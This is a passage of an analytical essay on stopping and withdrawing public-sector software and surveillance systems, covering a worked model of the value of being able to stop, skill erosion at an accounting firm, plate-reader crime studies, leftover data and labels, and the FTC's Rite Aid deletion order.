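The effects of software are often easier to predict than those of the car were, because an agency can test a program on old cases before using it on anyone. A test of Robodebt's income averaging on a few seasonal workers' payslips would have exposed the error. An agency can therefore avoid much of its early ignorance. But that ignorance may also persist long after a program is in use, because people cannot see what a secret risk score does to them, whereas anyone could smell exhaust fumes. Six years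 after the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI got its legal basis, a court still could not tell how officials had built or validated it.

Software and rented camera networks become harder to remove once an agency has arranged its staff, budgets and procedures around them. This is true even if a programmer can change a formula in an afternoon, or a city can start with ten cameras and pay by the year. Collingridge called this entrenchment, meaning that changing a developed technology requires changing everything that depends on it. For prediction and surveillance systems, most of what has to change is outside the program.

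Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can say how much of it to pay for without predicting a technology's harms, since the mistakes may turn out to be rare or trivial. He proposes treating prediction as a matter of degree. In 1990 people could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the first cars. Similarly, a city considering plate readers today can study what happened in hundreds of others. It cannot be certain of its own result, but it can estimate rough probabilities, which are enough to calculate what the ability to stop is worth.

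### What the ability to stop is worth

Suppose a welfare office is considering a system that would run for five years. There is a 70% chance that it will bring a net benefit of 10 a year, in millions of euros, and a 30% chance that it will do net harm of 20 a year. The office will find out which after the first year. If it cannot stop the system, the expected value is:

0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5

If it can stop at a cost of 5, it will keep a good system and end a bad one after a single year of harm. The expected value is then:

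0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × (20 + 5) = 27.5

The ability to stop is therefore worth 22.5, more than four times the value of the system without it. If c is the cost of stopping:

value of being able to stop = 0.3 × (80 − c)

The 80 is the harm the office avoids in the remaining four years. Once c reaches 80, stopping is no better than carrying on, so the ability to stop is worth nothing.

The formula partly answers Croy's question about how much flexibility to buy. If a better contract and regular staff training would reduce c from 40 to 5, they would raise the value of being able to stop from 12 to 22.5. The office should be willing to pay up to 10.5 for them at the start, despite a 70% chance that it will never need them.

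Collingridge's dilemma appears in the model if the truth takes longer to emerge and the cost of stopping grows in the meantime. In this table, the cost doubles every year:

| Years until the truth emerges | Harm that a stop would avoid | Cost of stopping | Value of being able to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 5 | 22.5 |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 6 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 0 |

An office that wrongly believes it can stop a system at low cost may make a worse choice than one that knows it cannot. Suppose the chances of benefit and harm are equal. Without a way to stop it, the system has an expected value of −25, so the office should reject it. If stopping costs 5, the expected value is 12.5, so the office should adopt it. If managers adopt the system on that basis and then discover that stopping would cost 80, they have accepted an expected loss of 25. Many of the cities that struggled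 to get their cameras switched off had underestimated the cost of stopping in this way.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the office learns after a year whether a system is good or bad, but in practice its evidence may be wrong. Suppose the office, relying on reviews, ends 80% of bad systems and 10% of good ones. Ending a good system loses 40 in future benefits plus the 5 for stopping, so the ability to stop is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 75 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 45, or 14.85, instead of the 22.5 it is worth with perfect evidence. Better reviews are therefore valuable even if they don't reduce the cost of stopping.

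More seriously, this calculation ignores that the people who decide may not be the people who suffer. Suppose that a bad system does harm of 20 a year, of which 5 falls on the office, in complaints and repayments, and 15 on benefit recipients. Over four years, stopping would prevent harm of 80 but save the office only 20. If stopping costs 50, an office that considers only its own budget will keep the system, even though stopping would be better overall. Benefit recipients under Robodebt were in this position until a court case shifted some of the cost to the government.

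Adding up benefits and harms also allows small gains for many people to outweigh the ruin of a few. A court that protects rights does not have to accept this, and the judges who ruled against SyRI did so without finding that its harms exceeded its benefits. Stopping a system after one year also does not help the people it harmed during that year.

The model also assumes that stopping returns the office to its position before it bought the system. If its staff have become worse at the work, stopping leaves the office worse off than it was then. For example, if the staff now do harm of 5 a year, stopping avoids only 15 a year instead of 20, and the most the office should pay to stop falls from 80 to 60.

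### An accounting firm forgets how to do its work

Researchers can seldom observe this loss of skill, because an organisation that relies on software has little reason to find out whether it could manage without it. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a northern European accounting firm, with almost 1,000 employees, that had recently done so. The paper draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them at the firm.

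From 2008 to 2015, the firm's accountants used specialised software to calculate depreciation, the yearly fall in the value of buildings, machines and vehicles. National rules allow the depreciation figure in a company's accounts to differ from the one it reports for tax, but accountants must track the difference. The software tracked this difference and produced reports that looked just like the tax office's forms.

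The software worked so well that the accountants stopped checking it. They seldom used the function that explained its calculations, and one recalled not paying attention during training because the software already covered the new rules. Managers had made one employee responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date, but did not require the others to attend outside courses or test what they knew. Because there were no visible errors, the managers had no business reason to be stricter.

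Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe reliance on automation as a vicious circle. Staff can make a difficult task easier by mastering it or by handing it to a machine. The machine helps at once, but staff then pay less attention and gradually forget how to do the task, which makes them rely on the machine even more.

In 2015 managers withdrew the software to put the whole firm on one system. The replacement had no equivalent function, so the accountants had to use spreadsheets. The employee responsible for the accountants' knowledge left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the firm's balance sheets did not match.

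The accountants had left out a step that the old software performed automatically. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, reports that nobody had done the step for two years because nobody knew it was necessary. The accountants therefore could not ask for it when the firm was planning the new system.

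The firm had to bring in consultants from the supplier whose software it had just dropped. Its accountants studied the software's manual and worked backwards from old reports to reconstruct the calculations. Managers made training compulsory and had staff write instructions for future cases. By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

The evidence comes from one firm, and according to the earlier paper, only three of the people interviewed had used both systems. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before the firm adopted the software, so the researchers relied on what people remembered. One of the three had never learned to do the task by hand, so the software had kept her from acquiring the skill. Some of the disruption came from the extra workload, which would have been a problem even for experts.

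A welfare office might take longer to notice such a loss. The accounting firm's clients and a tax agency could see that the numbers were wrong, but if caseworkers become worse at judging claims, the people they wrongly refuse may not know it. An office can guard against this by having staff regularly decide some cases without the software and testing the results. Britain's benefits department already withholds its fraud score from caseworkers, so they would not have to relearn how to judge a request without one.

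### Suppliers and missing alternatives

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that as an organisation loses skills, its supplier gains bargaining power. A police force may also depend on a supplier for other equipment. Denver dropped Flock's plate readers in February 2026 after a public backlash, and Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) reports that it has since turned to another company, Axon. The city planned a one-year, $150,000 contract, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Axon already supplied Denver's police with Tasers and body cameras. Its ten-year, $22 million contract for them expired in December 2025, and a new one began the next month.

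A one-year contract is a good choice by Collingridge's standard because the city can soon correct a mistake. But a police force that buys its Tasers, body cameras and plate readers from one company may find it harder to leave any one contract. Switching from Flock to another company could affect who can search the data, but cameras will still record drivers' movements. Counts of cities that have left Flock therefore overstate how many have given up plate readers.

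Stopping a system is most disruptive when an agency has no other way to do essential work, as with the American home-care formulas that courts struck down. Police who lose license plate readers can still investigate car thefts by other means, so the harm depends on how much less effective those means are.

### How much do plate readers reduce crime?

The best estimate so far of how fixed plate readers affect vehicle theft comes from a 2026 working paper by the criminologists Mourtgos and Adams, both former police officers. They summarise it in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank. They compared 216 American police agencies that had installed the readers with a control group of about 1,800. In the year after an agency's first camera went live, vehicle thefts fell by about 11% relative to the control group.

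The number of thefts that police solved rose by about 16%. American police solved 8.2% of vehicle thefts by arrest in 2023, so a 16% rise would mean about one more solved case per hundred thefts. The cameras did not detectably increase the share of stolen vehicles that police recovered, but the typical recovery came about six hours sooner.

These results are a real argument against stopping, though they may overstate the cameras' effect. The rise in solved cases began before the cameras went live, and Mourtgos and Adams attribute this early rise to departments buying cameras as part of a wider push against vehicle theft. That push could also explain some of the fall in thefts. They point out that other property crime did not fall as much, but a push against vehicle theft would produce the same pattern. Flock Safety's *Independent Study* says that the company supplied the installation data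 but neither paid for the research nor influenced its findings.

Two older experiments tested plate readers on patrol cars. One found no detectable effect on theft. In the other, *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona*, officers with readers checked eight times as many plates as officers checking by hand, made more arrests and recovered more stolen vehicles. But thefts fell only after a special unit checked plates by hand, and not after the same unit used readers. This result surprised the researchers. It suggests that a city should compare cameras with other uses of its officers' time, as well as with having no cameras.

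Cities often judge a shutdown by what happens to crime afterwards, which can mislead them when crime is also falling elsewhere. Denver had 29% fewer car thefts in April 2026, with its cameras off, than in April 2025, according to state-backed figures in Auto Buzz Today's *Denver Shuts Down Flock Cameras, Auto Theft Declines* (2026). Thefts fell by 39% across Colorado, so Denver had about 16% more than if it had matched the state's decline. That comparison favours the cameras, but one month in one city is weak evidence either way.

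Individual crimes are even weaker evidence. The Daily Wire's *What Happened When Flock Cameras Went Dark* describes a fatal shooting in El Cerrito, California, two days after the city removed the last of its 40 cameras. Two of them had covered the intersection where the shooting happened. Police identified the suspect's vehicle with a neighbouring agency's cameras, but the gunman was still at large. Nobody can tell whether the missing cameras would have led to an arrest. The case does suggest that a city that removes its cameras can still benefit from its neighbours' cameras, as long as the neighbours keep them.

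Mourtgos and Adams did not measure the cameras' harm to privacy. They cite a *Washington Post* count of at least 50 officers charged or accused over misuse of plate readers, often to follow women they knew. In one Missouri city, officers gave a one-word reason for 85% of searches and tied fewer than 3% to a criminal case. Mourtgos and Adams recommend compulsory outside audits and limits on how long police keep the data. If audits could prevent most of the misuse, they would preserve more of the benefit than a shutdown, but they would not satisfy people who object to the police recording every driver's movements at all.

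### What takes the place of a risk score

When an agency withdraws a risk score, officials go back to deciding without it, and their judgement may be worse. For example, most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study made worse decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. An agency should therefore compare the score with whatever would replace it.

How much an agency loses by switching off a system varies widely. Durham police probably lost little accuracy when they dropped HART, because their officers' own forecasts had been nearly as good. Allegheny County might lose more. If its hotline staff went back to choosing calls as they did before they had the child-welfare score, they would investigate about 130 fewer of every 1,000 calls in the highest-risk group. Staff who have never worked without the score might do worse. But more investigations are not always better, and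 some of those families might prefer not to be investigated.

To learn what it would lose without a score, an agency can suspend it in some randomly chosen offices and compare their results with those of the others. Denver could not make this comparison because it switched off all its cameras at once. A suspension can also reveal tasks that nobody knew the software was doing, as happened at the accounting firm. If the suspension covers only some offices, the others can still fill the gap.

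A breakdown is also a chance to find out whether people want a technology. In *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala recall the political theorist Langdon Winner's suggestion to leave a broken technology unrepaired for a while for this purpose. They contrast this with "patching", a term from Kevin Carillon's study of a public broadcaster, where staff kept a recommendation system running without addressing the causes of its failures. Leaving a system broken is cruel if it pays people's rent, but reasonable if it only ranks files for inspection.

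### What remains in files, models and routines

Frimpong calls the lasting effects of a withdrawn system "AI debris" and divides them into six types, each with a question that an auditor can ask:

| Type | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do people distrust the institution even if the system never affected them? |
| Accountability | Can the institution name someone who is responsible for repairing the damage? |
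| Capability | Could staff do the task competently today without the system? |
| Data | Do current records still contain the system's classifications? |
| Procedural | Do working routines still assume that the system's outputs exist? |
| Equity | Are particular people still suffering from its past decisions? |

The list is a useful reminder of where to look, but it is mostly conceptual. Frimpong illustrates it with a hiring tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017. The tool learned from a decade of mostly male hires and marked down applications that contained the word "women's". Frimpong acknowledges that there is no independent evidence of how the tool affected recruiters after Amazon withdrew it, and that any lasting influence is inferred.

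The aftermath of the Dutch childcare benefits affair is well documented, but the model was only one cause of the harm, so it is hard to say how much of the aftermath counts as AI debris. The question about staff competence is also hard to answer, because caseworkers who do badly without the system may have lost their skills or may never have been good at the task. Only a test from before the system arrived could show which.

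Other cases provide stronger evidence for some of these effects. The accounting firm is a clear example of lost capability. The Dutch neighbourhood projects that continued after the SyRI judgment show that a routine can outlast a system, and the Los Angeles recordings in Flock's cloud are an example of leftover data.

A system's labels can do harm even if nobody uses the software again. If a file still describes a household as high-risk, the next caseworker may be suspicious of the household without knowing where the label came from. Deleting the software does not correct the file, so the agency has to find every record that contains the system's output, including copies it sent to other agencies.

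A withdrawn system can also influence its replacement. Suppose that 10% of households in each of two districts were overpaid. The old score led inspectors to check 400 of 1,000 households in district A, but only 100 of 1,000 in district B. They found 40 overpayments in A and 10 in B. If the designers of a new model treat every unchecked household as correctly paid, their data will show overpayment rates of 4% and 1%. The new model will rate households in A as four times as risky, although the true rates are equal. France's benefit fund avoids this problem by building its score from randomly selected files.

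Frimpong proposes a protocol for withdrawing a system. An agency would first preserve the system's outputs and decision logs, then check its data, routines and staff skills, give people a way to challenge past decisions, and name an official responsible for the remaining problems. Frimpong admits that few organisations would do this voluntarily, because they would be collecting evidence against themselves. The protocol therefore depends on regulators or large customers requiring it, and on some legal protection for organisations that report their failures honestly. That protection would need limits, because if it covered compensation claims as well as fines, the people harmed by the system would have to bear their own losses.

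### Orders to delete images and models

A regulator can order a company to delete what a system leaves behind. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Its database held tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, and the system produced thousands of false matches, which were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. Employees acting on matches followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police.

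The proposed order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the images and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* lists photographs, videos, and derived data and models among the material covered. Deleting only the photographs would have let a company keep the benefit of collecting them, because a model retains what it learned from its training data.

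Rite Aid denied wrongdoing and said it had stopped using the software more than three years earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Rite Aid’s proposed biometrics ban would sideline it for 5 years*. The deletion order therefore came long after the shutdown. An agency or city can avoid this delay by putting a deletion deadline in the original contract.

Deletion orders have limits. Rite Aid could tell a supplier to delete its copies, but it could not search the supplier's servers to check. The order would not cover a supplier's general face-matching software if the supplier had built it from other images. It also could not erase a police report that began with a false match. The terms the FTC announced included no compensation for customers.

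Deletion can also conflict with the first step of Frimpong's protocol. A customer whom a store wrongly accused may need the image and the match record to prove it, and researchers may need the model to find out whom it misidentified. But as long as the company holds this material, the company could use it again or someone could steal it. An independent body could keep a sealed copy for a fixed period while the company deletes its own. That body could use the records to find and notify the people affected, and destroy the copy once their claims are settled.
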